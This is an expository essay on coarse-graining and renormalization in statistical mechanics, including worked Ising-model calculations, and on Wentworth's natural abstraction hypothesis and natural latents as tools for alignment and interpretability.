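# Coarse-graining from statistical mechanics in natural abstractions and interpretability

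## Coarse-graining and renormalization in statistical mechanics

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a physical system with a shorter one that keeps a few summary quantities and discards the rest. It is a technique from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motions of its molecules. The renormalization group (RG) makes coarse-graining systematic. Physicists coarse-grain a system repeatedly, in small steps, and record how the strengths of its interactions change each time. Kenneth Wilson won the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physics for using this method to explain how matter behaves near certain phase transitions.

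AI researchers have since borrowed these ideas in two ways. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses coarse-graining to model how minds form concepts, while other researchers look to the renormalization group for tools to interpret neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of numerical units, and the values of those units on a given input are its internal representation of that input. A feature is either a property of the data that the network represents, such as the presence of a face in a picture, or the internal component that represents that property. Both lines of work use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of mutual information with a perfect record of it and zero bits with an independent toss.

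### A gas in a box

The microstate of a gas of N molecules in a sealed, insulated box is the complete list of their positions and momenta, which comes to 6N numbers. Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, counts a system as macroscopic when N is around 10²⁰ or more, which makes the list far too long to write down. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps each microstate to a summary. Lebowitz's example divides the box into cells, far fewer than there are molecules, and records the number of particles, the momentum and the energy in each cell to within some tolerance. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same summary. Swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the macrostate. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-Graining*, describes such a summary as "lossy but true", meaning that it omits detail but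 adds nothing from outside.

A few numbers are enough to predict the gas's large-scale behavior because nearly all the microstates it can reach look alike on that scale. The energy, volume and number of molecules stay constant in a closed box, and together they determine which microstates are reachable. Lebowitz finds that the microstates with every molecule in the left half of the box occupy about 2⁻ᴺ times the phase-space volume of those with an almost exactly even split. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, puts the share of microstates outside equilibrium at about one part in 10 to the power 10²⁰. Quantities such as pressure are sums over the whole gas in which each term depends on only a few molecules, and such sums are nearly equal for almost every microstate. Someone who knows the energy, volume and particle number can therefore predict the pressure after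 the gas has settled, and knowing the 6N numbers that specify the microstate would barely improve the prediction.

A gas that has not yet reached equilibrium needs a longer summary, such as the density and velocity in each cell, and an equation that computes the next summary from the present one. Such an equation works when the molecular motions carry almost every microstate of one macrostate into the same later macrostate. This is hard to prove. Oscar Lanford proved it in 1975 for a dilute gas, but only for about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the equations of fluid motion from colliding particles, using a proof that holds over long times.

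The counting argument also has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) notes that in some systems the non-equilibrium macrostates together contain more microstates than the equilibrium one. It adds that Boltzmann's original count works only if the grid of cells runs parallel to the position and momentum axes, and that no justification for this choice is entirely satisfactory. Whether a coarse-graining depends on the observer is therefore an open question even for a gas.

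### One renormalization step

Averaging over cells works when fluctuations die out at larger scales. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), gives fluid flow as the standard case and water boiling under rising pressure as a harder one. As the pressure rises, the densities of the water and steam approach each other, and at about 218 atmospheres the difference vanishes. At this critical point, bubbles of steam and drops of water mix at every size from the atomic to the visible. No single cell size gives a good summary, because fluctuations larger and smaller than the cell matter equally. Wilson therefore averaged out the fluctuations one length scale at a time, beginning with the smallest.

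The usual example is the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each site of a lattice holds a spin with the value +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. The probability of a configuration is proportional to e⁻ᴴ, where H is its energy divided by the temperature. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature, so K decreases as the temperature rises.

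Kadanoff (2011), in *Relating Theories via Renormalization*, illustrates the step with 81 spins on a square lattice. The physicist groups them into nine blocks of nine and gives each block one new spin, which points the way most of the old ones do. The probability of each arrangement of block spins is the sum of the probabilities of all the old arrangements that produce it:

e^(−H′(new)) = Σ B(new, old) · e^(−H(old)), summed over the old spins.

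Here B is the blocking rule. For each old arrangement, the values of B over all new arrangements must add up to one, which keeps the total, and hence the free energy, the same. The physicist then shrinks all lengths until the blocks are as far apart as the old spins were, writes H′ in the same form as H, and reads off the new couplings. Wilson extended Kadanoff's earlier scheme by allowing every coupling that the symmetries of the problem permit, so that the step becomes a function from one list of couplings to another.

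### The Ising chain

In one dimension the whole calculation takes a few lines, which MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group* sets out. Picture a long row of spins, each interacting with its two neighbours with strength K. Remove every second spin by summing over its two values, a procedure that physicists call decimation. A removed spin s between two survivors a and b contributes

e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)) = 2 cosh K(a+b).

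This equals 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would give A·e^(K′) in the first case and A·e^(−K′) in the second, for some constant A. Dividing one by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The match is exact because there are two cases and two unknowns. The remaining spins are two spacings apart, so halving all lengths gives an Ising chain again, with K′ in place of K.

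Starting from K = 1, four successive steps give couplings of about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. This movement of the couplings under repeated steps is the RG flow. A value that a step leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and the chain has two. One is K = 0, where the spins are independent, and nearby values flow towards it. The other is infinite K, where all the spins agree. It is unstable because a large but finite K decreases by about 0.35 at every step until it is no longer large, and then falls quickly towards zero. Every chain above absolute zero has a finite K, so it looks disordered at large enough scales.

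The mutual information between adjacent spins also falls. At K = 1, two adjacent spins share 0.47 bits. After three steps, adjacent surviving spins, which were originally eight places apart, share about 0.009 bits.

### Relevance and physical universality

In two or more dimensions, the Ising model has a third fixed point, at a coupling between zero and infinity. A magnet hotter than its critical temperature flows to zero coupling, and a colder one flows to infinite coupling. A magnet at exactly its critical temperature flows to the third fixed point, which governs its behaviour at that temperature.

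Near a fixed point, Kadanoff measures how far the couplings are from their fixed-point values and forms combinations of these deviations that each step multiplies by a constant. If the step enlarges the lattice spacing by a factor ℓ, a deviation h becomes ℓʸh. A parameter is relevant if y is positive, so that the deviation grows, and irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks. With ℓ = 2, a deviation of 0.001 passes 1 after ten steps if y = 1, and a deviation of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten steps if y = −1. Both terms are technical, unrelated to anyone's interests, and defined relative to a particular fixed point. Near the infinite-coupling fixed point of the chain, for example, a weak magnetic field is relevant because it doubles with each decimation.

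Irrelevant parameters explain why magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, which had puzzled physicists. As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature T_c, its magnetization vanishes roughly as (T_c − T)^β, with β near 1/3. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes with the same exponent as the fluid nears its critical point. Lev Landau's earlier theory, which ignored fluctuations larger than atoms, predicted 1/2 for both. Magnets and fluids have almost nothing in common at the molecular level, but the parameters in which they differ are mostly irrelevant and shrink under coarse-graining, so both flow to the same fixed point and have its exponents. This is called physical universality here to distinguish it from the claim that different neural networks learn the same features. An experimenter still has to tune the relevant parameters. A fluid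 has two, temperature and density, which *Crackling Noise and Avalanches* matches to the two unstable directions of its fixed point.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *New Theory for Phase Transitions Awarded* (1982) reduces what remains after coarse-graining to two numbers, the dimension of space and the number of components of the order parameter, which is the quantity that distinguishes the phases. Magnetization along a single axis and a density difference each have one component. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) adds that the interactions must be short-range.

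Many quantities other than the exponents still differ between systems, including the coupling K at which they become critical. The two-dimensional Ising model becomes critical at K = 0.441 on a square lattice and at K = 0.275 on a triangular one, though the temperature exponent y is exactly 1 on both.

### Why the choice of scheme matters

Decimation of the chain stays exact because each removed spin has only two neighbours. On a square lattice it has four. Remove half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, and each one leaves behind the factor 2 cosh K(a+b+c+d), which takes three different values: one if its neighbours all agree, another if they split three to one, a third if they split evenly. A nearest-neighbour coupling among the survivors cannot reproduce all three. The lecture notes in the University of Mississippi's *The 2-Dimensional Ising Model* (2014) give the couplings that can:

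- between nearest neighbours, ¼ ln cosh 4K
- between diagonal neighbours, ⅛ ln cosh 4K
- among the four spins around a square, ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K

At the critical coupling these are 0.275, 0.137 and −0.036. A second decimation has to start from all three and generates more interactions. Their number and range grow with every step, as MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* explains, so any practical calculation has to keep only some of them.

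The choice of which couplings to drop can determine whether the model has a phase transition. Dropping the diagonal and four-spin couplings gives the rule K′ = ¼ ln cosh 4K. K′ is always less than K, so every coupling flows to zero and the model loses its phase transition. Adding the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one restores the transition, but at the wrong value of K. MIT's notes work through two other approximations. Niemeijer and van Leeuwen group the spins of a triangular lattice into threes, take a majority vote and treat the links between groups as a small correction. Migdal and Kadanoff move some of the links of a square lattice onto the remaining ones, then decimate as in the chain.

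| Approximation | Critical K found | Exact critical K | y for temperature (exact value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimation, diagonal coupling added in | 0.507 | 0.441 | 1.07 |
| Niemeijer–van Leeuwen, first order | 0.336 | 0.275 | 0.88 |
| Migdal–Kadanoff | 0.305 | 0.441 | 0.75 |

Carrying the Niemeijer–van Leeuwen scheme to second order moves y from 0.88 to 1.05, but MIT's notes call the close agreement "probably accidental".

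Keeping more couplings improves accuracy. Wilson kept 418 for the two-dimensional Ising model, got very accurate results, and confirmed his guess that the shortest-range couplings matter most. The other couplings are still far from negligible. In *Renormalization group maps for Ising models in lattice-gas variables*, Kennedy (2009) computed the effect of a single majority-rule step on the critical model and found at least 131 distinct couplings larger than 0.01 and at least 4,023 larger than 0.0001, using 0 and 1 for the spin values. With the usual ±1 values, the size of a given coupling varied considerably with the truncation method.

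Coarse-grained systems do not always have well-behaved couplings. *On the prevalence of non-Gibbsian states in mathematical physics* (Van Enter, 2012) shows that after decimation of the two-dimensional Ising model at low temperature, no well-behaved set of couplings reproduces the statistics of the surviving spins. This problem disappears at high temperature. Wilson also warned that a crude approximation can produce a fixed point that the full transformation lacks. Mathematicians have made some progress on firmer foundations. *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance* (Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov, 2025) proves that a whole neighbourhood of models flows to the high-temperature fixed point under its scheme. The longer-term aim is to construct the critical fixed point rigorously.

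Exactness doesn't guarantee a useful summary, either. A lecture from Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, discusses Israeli and Goldenfeld's search for coarse-grainings of Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton that can carry out any computation. They required that coarse-graining and then running the simpler rule give the same result as running Rule 110 and then coarse-graining. One solution sorted blocks of cells into those that Rule 110 can never produce and those it can. This solution met the requirement exactly but was almost useless, because it discarded everything that makes Rule 110 interesting. The lecturer concludes that physicists usually choose a coarse-graining with some idea of what they want to use it for.

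### What the method relies on

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to carry renormalization over to neural networks, where the ingredients are less obvious than in nature. A lattice of spins supplies all of them from the start:

- A notion of distance. Blocks have to group spins that are close together, and "long-range" has to mean something.
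- Interactions that are mostly local and remain so after each step. Wilson relied on this to rank the couplings: only finitely many fit inside a small patch of lattice, and those are the ones to keep. If distant spins interacted as strongly as adjacent ones, he would have had no such reason to stop at 418.
- A scale to move along, with a finest level at which to begin. For the chain this is the spacing between surviving spins, which starts at one lattice spacing and doubles with each decimation.
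- A rescaling rule that returns the coarse system to the form of the original. Without it K and K′ would describe two different kinds of model, and it would make no sense to call a coupling growing, shrinking or fixed.

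## How Wentworth defines a natural abstraction

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has low-dimensional summaries that most minds learn and humans already use. Testing it requires defining these summaries without referring to any particular mind. Wentworth started from the example of a gas and generalized in stages, first to information that matters far away, then to information that persists over any distance, and finally to natural latents, which are defined exactly and come with a theorem about translation between minds.

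### Growing uncertainty in a gas

Counting microstates is one way to explain why a few numbers can predict a gas's behavior. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) argues instead from an observer's uncertainty. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any error in the observer's knowledge of their velocities, so the errors grow exponentially. A molecule in ordinary air travels nearly 200 times its diameter between collisions, and each collision multiplies an error in its direction by roughly a hundred. An initial error of one part in 10²⁰ therefore makes the prediction useless after about ten collisions, which take little more than a billionth of a second. Only the conserved energy, volume and particle number remain useful, and the observer can soon do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the equilibrium spread of molecular velocities, for those three values.

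This argument hardly depends on who the observer is, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence all end up with the same three numbers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is critical of much of Wentworth's mathematics, also hopes that different observers will converge in this way. He pictures a plateau on which extra intelligence doesn't improve predictions until the observer can simulate every molecule exactly.

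The argument needs some initial uncertainty and some time to pass. Newton's laws are reversible, so collisions preserve information about the starting state, but they spread it over correlations among so many molecules that nobody could measure them precisely enough to use it.

### Information at a distance

In the gas, the details stop mattering after a long time. Wentworth's early essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* extends the idea to separation in space, or in any network of variables. Decide which variables count as near to one another, then look for a function f of a nearby group that keeps everything the group reveals about the variables far away:

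P(far | near) = P(far | f(near)).

All other information can be discarded. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path treats other stars as points with a mass and a position. The correction for a star's shape shrinks at least as fast as the square of the ratio of its radius to its distance. For a star of the Sun's size at the distance of the nearest star to the Sun, that square is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Similarly, someone who types 4+3 into a computer can ignore everything about the voltages in the processor except the numbers they encode. Wentworth confirmed to a reader that "near" and "far" here replace the terms "microscopic" and "macroscopic" used in physics.

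The essay adds a causal version for planning. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can ignore the details of the route out of San Francisco, except for the choice of highway and the time of arrival. This must hold whichever route the driver then picks within Los Angeles, so the summary must predict the effects of interventions as well as observations. Such summaries can leave out details that matter. One reader gave the example of row hammer, an attack in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows, so that electrical details a programmer normally ignores affect the output.

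### The Telephone Theorem

Picture a region surrounded by nested boundaries M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which screens off everything inside it from everything outside. Information about M₁ can reach M₃ only through M₂, so the mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ can never rise as n grows. It cannot fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit. Wentworth named this result after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Far enough out, each boundary passes on nearly everything about M₁ that has got that far, and in the limit

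P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁).

In the Ising chain, the information that a spin shares with the first one falls to zero with distance at any finite K, but at infinite K one bit survives at any distance. Wentworth's example of information that survives is the energy of a gas.

Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. In a detailed review of his work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. It still holds if each player passes on a whole encyclopedia word for word, in which case the "summary" is the entire encyclopedia. Wentworth largely conceded, writing that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics for a step that is "arguably not true in general at all". The natural abstraction hypothesis includes the claim that summaries are low-dimensional, so that claim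 needs other support.

The reviewers also warned against reading the theorem as a claim about exactly conserved quantities. Suppose M₁ is a normally distributed number with variance 1, and each step to the next boundary adds independent normal noise, whose standard deviation is ½ at the first step and halves at each later step. The mutual information with M₁ falls from 1.16 bits at the second boundary towards a limit of exactly 1 bit, even though no non-constant quantity is exactly equal on two successive boundaries.

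Soares's more basic complaint was that the theorem applies only in an infinite limit, and he saw no sensible statement about finite distances that would lead to it in that limit. The concepts it is supposed to explain, such as trees and windows, matter at finite distances. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations, and that when he spoke with Soares, his confidence in how widely they applied was near its peak.

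### Gibbs ensembles and exponential families

Wentworth first hoped to compute abstractions in simulations by treating each small region as approximately linear. The plan failed because the information that chaos wipes out depends on motion over the whole system and cannot be determined from a small region. He then turned to the tools that physicists already use for chaotic systems. The two he names, conserved quantities and exponential families, both come from Gibbs's account of equilibrium, and neither involves the renormalization group.

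A Gibbs ensemble assigns probabilities to microstates. For a gas at temperature T, the probability of microstate x is e^(−E(x)/kT)/Z, where E is the energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. However many molecules there are, x enters only through one number, its energy. An exponential family allows a fixed list of such numbers:

P(x | θ) = h(x) · e^(θ₁f₁(x) + … + θₘfₘ(x)) / Z(θ).

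The values f₁(x) to fₘ(x) contain all the information in x about the parameters θ. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, only exponential families allow a summary of fixed size however many independent samples there are. Wentworth generalized the theorem and conjectured that distant parts of the world follow exponential families, with the conserved quantities of the Telephone Theorem as the f's. This would have supplied the missing argument for low dimension, but he had only rough arguments and no general proof. Soares considered the interesting consequences a fairly shallow result of an overly strong assumption.

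### A similar rule in renormalization

Physicists reached a related definition through work on renormalization. They usually choose the blocking rule by judgement, but in *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel had a neural network choose it. Their method places a buffer of spins between a block V and a distant environment E, then picks the new block variables H, computed from V, that maximize the mutual information between H and E. The buffer excludes purely local correlations. If two spins in the block always agree but are independent of everything else, this rule ignores them, whereas a rule designed to reconstruct the block would have to record them. The algorithm carried out repeated renormalization steps with no prior knowledge of the system, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel used it to extract the Ising model's critical exponent.

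In *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues proved that when H keeps all of the block's information about the environment, the coarse-graining step does not increase the range of the interactions. Decimation on a square lattice does increase it. In the Ising chain, an H that keeps all of this information is easy to find, because a block affects the rest of the chain only through its two end spins.

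The main difference from Wentworth's condition is that Koch-Janusz and Ringel fix the number of new variables and keep as much information as will fit, while Wentworth requires the summary to keep everything relevant, however large that makes it.

### Natural latents

A latent variable, such as the bias of a die, is not observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the infinite sequence of boundaries with two conditions on a latent variable Λ and the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system.

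- Mediation: the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · … · P(xₙ | λ). Rolls of a die are independent given its bias.
- Redundancy: any single part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ) for some functions f₁ to fₙ. Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. It exists exactly when the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines, and many systems have no such quantity. The approximate version allows some error in each condition, measured in bits. For redundancy, the error is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing part i.

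The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. For two parts the proof is short. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Fix a value λ of the mediator. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two are always equal, so for any value r

P(R = r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)².

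Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so R takes one value with certainty once λ is fixed. R is therefore a function of Λ.

With errors ε_med for mediation and ε_red for each redundancy condition, the uncertainty about R given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, since either batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

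A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

### Temperature as a natural latent

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A million molecules of ordinary air fill a cube about a third of a micrometre across. Their average kinetic energy gives the temperature with a relative error of √(2/(3 × 10⁶)), or about 0.08%, which is a quarter of a kelvin at room temperature. Temperature estimates from two distant chunks of this size are therefore nearly equal, and given the temperature, the molecules in the two chunks are very nearly independent.

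The word "approximately" matters here, because temperature is continuous and no chunk reveals it exactly. Suppose an observer initially knows only that the gas is between 250 and 350 kelvin. Two chunks then share about 6.1 bits of information. Rounding the temperature to the nearest 5 kelvin gives a variable that either chunk determines to within 0.13 bits, so redundancy nearly holds. But both chunks also contain information about the finer digits, so they still share about 2 bits after conditioning on the rounded value. Finer rounding improves mediation and worsens redundancy. Larger chunks do not remove this trade-off, because they determine more digits and therefore share more. They do make the errors small relative to the total shared information, so temperature is a natural latent in a weaker sense.

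### Translation between two agents

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world. Bob may use any latent that mediates between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can compute the value of hers, however much the two models differ internally.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among mediators only natural latents guarantee a translation. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could choose X₂. For Alice to be sure of a translation in either case, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

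The guarantee assumes that both agents divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. It allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it may fail if the agents' predictions differ even slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are very close, by a standard measure, but their natural latents differ substantially.

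A translation also preserves information without fixing its form. For example, the temperature and its logarithm are equally good natural latents. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized the theory for not addressing how a mind would encode an abstraction, and Wentworth agreed entirely. *The Plan* still lists natural representations as an open problem, along with the laws that relate high-level variables, such as the gas law, which doesn't follow from knowing that pressure, volume and temperature are the right variables.

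### Parity and the choice of parts

The parity of a random string of bits is not a natural latent, even though parity is easy to compute and useful for detecting transmission errors. In a string that records 100 fair coin tosses, the parity is whether the number of ones is odd. Any 99 of the bits leave the parity completely uncertain, so it fails redundancy as badly as a variable can. It also fails mediation, because the bits are independent, but someone who knows the parity can work out the last bit from the other 99.

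Whether a natural latent exists can depend on how the system is divided into parts. Suppose 100-bit strings always contain an even number of ones and are otherwise random. If each string is divided into two 50-bit halves, the halves always have the same parity and are otherwise independent, so the parity of a half is an exact natural latent. If the same strings are divided into 100 single bits, there is no natural latent, because only a constant is redundant over the bits and a constant does not mediate between them.

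Wentworth and Lorell use this freedom to choose variables. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so they treat 1,000 rolls as two groups of 500, each of which gives a good estimate. Chan, Lang and Jenner regarded the definition's dependence on the choice of variables as a weakness. Wentworth replied that the locality of physical influences strongly favours one way of dividing the world, and that it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant patches of space into one variable. His critics were not fully persuaded, since physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This description mixes all of the particles, yet it seems reasonable.

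### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The definition above is the deterministic one, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives its minimality, maximality and uniqueness. An earlier, stochastic definition requires only that a single part reveal as much about Λ as all the parts together do, even if that leaves Λ uncertain. In one reader's example, a bathroom's temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether the occupant has goose pimples. If both change at the same threshold temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the occupant's skin, but still does not know it exactly. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, while the coarser variable "above or below the threshold" is a deterministic one.

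Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, while deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate stochastic latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable error, and offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025. They published their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw, a step that could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it and marked the proof as invalid. Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true, because in their numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error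 of the best stochastic one.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. For any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other contributors have since reduced the constant to 96, shown that it cannot be below 1.948, and proved versions for more than two variables. Lorell is still looking for a simpler proof that people can follow.

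The theorem is useful for the gas only if its constant is small. Temperature mediates between two chunks with essentially no error, but estimating it from both chunks is √2 times more precise than estimating it from one. This leaves half a bit of error on each of the two redundancy conditions, or one bit in total. With a constant of 96, the theorem therefore guarantees only a deterministic latent with at most 96 bits of error. The two chunks share only 6.1 bits, so a latent that never varies would have less error than that. A constant near 2 would lower the bound to about two bits.

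## Whether different minds must reach the same abstractions

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem applies once somebody uses a natural latent, but it gives no reason to expect that real minds do. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. Little of the information in one part of the world survives to distant parts.
2. The system, and not the observer, determines which information survives.
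3. A predictor with limited memory will keep that information and drop the rest.
4. Human concepts summarize information of this kind.
5. Trained neural networks therefore contain the same concepts, in a form that researchers can recover.

The last premise matters most in practice. Wentworth hopes to make AI safe by searching a system's internal concepts for a good target and then making the system pursue it. This requires that the system have such a concept and that researchers can find it.

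### How much information survives

The Telephone Theorem leaves the amount of surviving information open, so the first premise is a claim about the actual world. Wentworth supports it by arguing that physical influences are local, so information about a distant event passes through many intermediate layers, and that noise and chaos degrade it at each one. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat gains nothing from tracking the cat's individual hairs, because their effects are lost before they reach the mouse, whereas information about the cat's position and direction does reach it. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the world has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they base this on examples like this one, not on a theorem.

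Information travels much farther in some systems than in others. Two spins a thousand places apart in the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point share about 0.011 bits, slightly more than two spins eight places apart in the Ising chain at K = 1. What counts as distant also varies. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise in another galaxy. The mathematics doesn't determine which distance to use.

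### Whether the observer chooses the summary

Critics of the hypothesis challenge its strongest example, the gas. To count microstates, a physicist has to divide a continuous space of positions and momenta into cells, and the laws of motion do not determine the size of those cells. The coarse-grained entropy rises while the entropy of the exact probability distribution stays constant, so the increase can look like a product of the physicist's description. Renormalization also involves choices, such as the blocking rule. Another observer might choose differently and reach different abstractions.

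Some of these choices make little difference. Doubling the volume of the cells in each molecule's space of positions and momenta lowers the entropy of every macrostate of N molecules by Nk ln 2, so the differences between macrostates stay the same as long as the cells remain small. Different blocking rules give different couplings for the two-dimensional Ising model, but every sound rule leads to the same exact temperature exponent. Wentworth likewise thinks that information at a distance is a feature of the universe, as energy conservation is. He grants that somebody has to write the equations down, but argues that aliens with a very different physics would either make predictions equivalent to ours or get things wrong.

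That works well for conserved quantities, but a tree is not a conserved quantity. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, offers a more general criterion: a coarse-graining is justified if its summary evolves by a law of its own, which makes no reference to the discarded details. The method splits the probability distribution over microstates into a part that the coarse-graining keeps, ρₖ, and a part that it discards, ρ_d. The kept part then obeys an exact equation of the form

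dρₖ(t)/dt = F(t) ρ_d(0) + ∫₀ᵗ G(s) ρₖ(t − s) ds.

The first term is the influence of the details discarded at the start, and the integral is the influence of the summary's past. If ρ_d is zero at the start and G dies away before ρₖ has changed much, the equation reduces to dρₖ/dt ≈ Dρₖ, where D is the integral of G over all times. The present summary alone then determines the next one. Diffusion and radioactive decay both follow equations of this type.

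Robertson prefers this to the usual justification for coarse-graining, which is that people cannot measure the discarded details. Deriving a diffusion equation does not require knowing a microscope's resolution, and a better microscope would not change the equation. Matching what human instruments can measure is also not enough to justify a coarse-graining, because some sets of observable quantities have no self-contained law. For example, the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge is easy to define, but it is a useless summary if predicting its movement requires following each person and averaging again.

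The criterion makes the search for a coarse-graining more like discovery than choice, because the system determines whether a summary has a law of its own. But the criterion admits too many summaries, and it doesn't determine which of them an observer will want. Israeli and Goldenfeld imposed a very similar condition on Rule 110, and a nearly useless solution satisfied it. Robertson grants that usefulness may depend on human interests, and that a creature small enough to manipulate single molecules might not regard the second law of thermodynamics as an obvious regularity.

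### The spin-echo experiment

Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiment is a hard case for both Wentworth and Robertson, because order that seems to have disappeared comes back. A radio pulse makes the nuclear spins in a sample point the same way, and they then rotate about a magnetic field. The field varies slightly across the sample, so some spins rotate faster than others, and their combined signal fades to nothing as they fan out. For example, two spins whose rates differ by 50 turns per second point in opposite directions after 10 milliseconds and cancel. A second pulse then reverses each spin's angle, so the spins that were ahead are now behind by the same amount. The faster spins catch up, and after another 10 milliseconds all the spins line up again and emit an echo.

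Just before the second pulse, the sample gives no more signal than one whose spins point in random directions. But the pulse produces an echo only from the first sample, so the total magnetization is not an adequate summary. It omits the correlation between each spin's angle and the strength of the field around it. Robertson reports that Ridderbos and Redhead, among others, rejected the whole coarse-graining framework for this reason. Robertson concludes only that coarse-graining shouldn't be expected to work here, because the experiment plainly violates the conditions for a self-contained law. Robertson's only explanation for why such cases should be rare is that "nature is kind".

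Wentworth's argument from chaos is a better answer for a gas. Hahn's spins barely affect one another, so an error in a spin's rate makes its angle drift only in proportion to time, and a single pulse can undo the spreading. Errors in a gas grow exponentially, so running it backwards after ten collisions would require reversing the velocities to within about one part in 10²⁰. Even in Hahn's experiment, the echo weakens with a longer wait because neighbouring spins disturb one another in ways that the pulse does not reverse.

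The experiment still counts against the idea that the system alone determines which information survives coarse-graining. An observer without a pulse generator can predict the signal from the magnetization, but one with a generator also needs to know that the spins started out aligned, and how long ago. That summary is still short, though what it must include depends on what the observer can do to the sample.

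### Senses and goals

An observer's goals might matter in the same way. Suppose someone cares only about where one molecule will be. The pressure of the gas carries almost no information about that, so pressure looks like a poor abstraction for this person. Wentworth answered this objection in a 2024 conversation by saying that observers don't get to pick which macrostates to track. Collisions make the molecule's later position unpredictable from any realistic measurement, so the usual few variables still contain everything useful that the observer could know about it, even if they don't reduce the uncertainty at all.

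Wentworth agreed that this argument starts from what the observer can sense. Different sensors distinguish different sets of microstates, and the best summary for one set may not be the best for another. But he expects these differences to shrink as agents become more capable. If a game reveals its winning condition only near the end, players do well to gather resources and general-purpose tools first, and many real goals are like that. Agents with such goals have a reason to learn many abstractions and to extend their senses, as humans did when they built thermal cameras. Wentworth thinks he could probably understand even an AI's goal about "molecular squiggles" once he paid attention to it.

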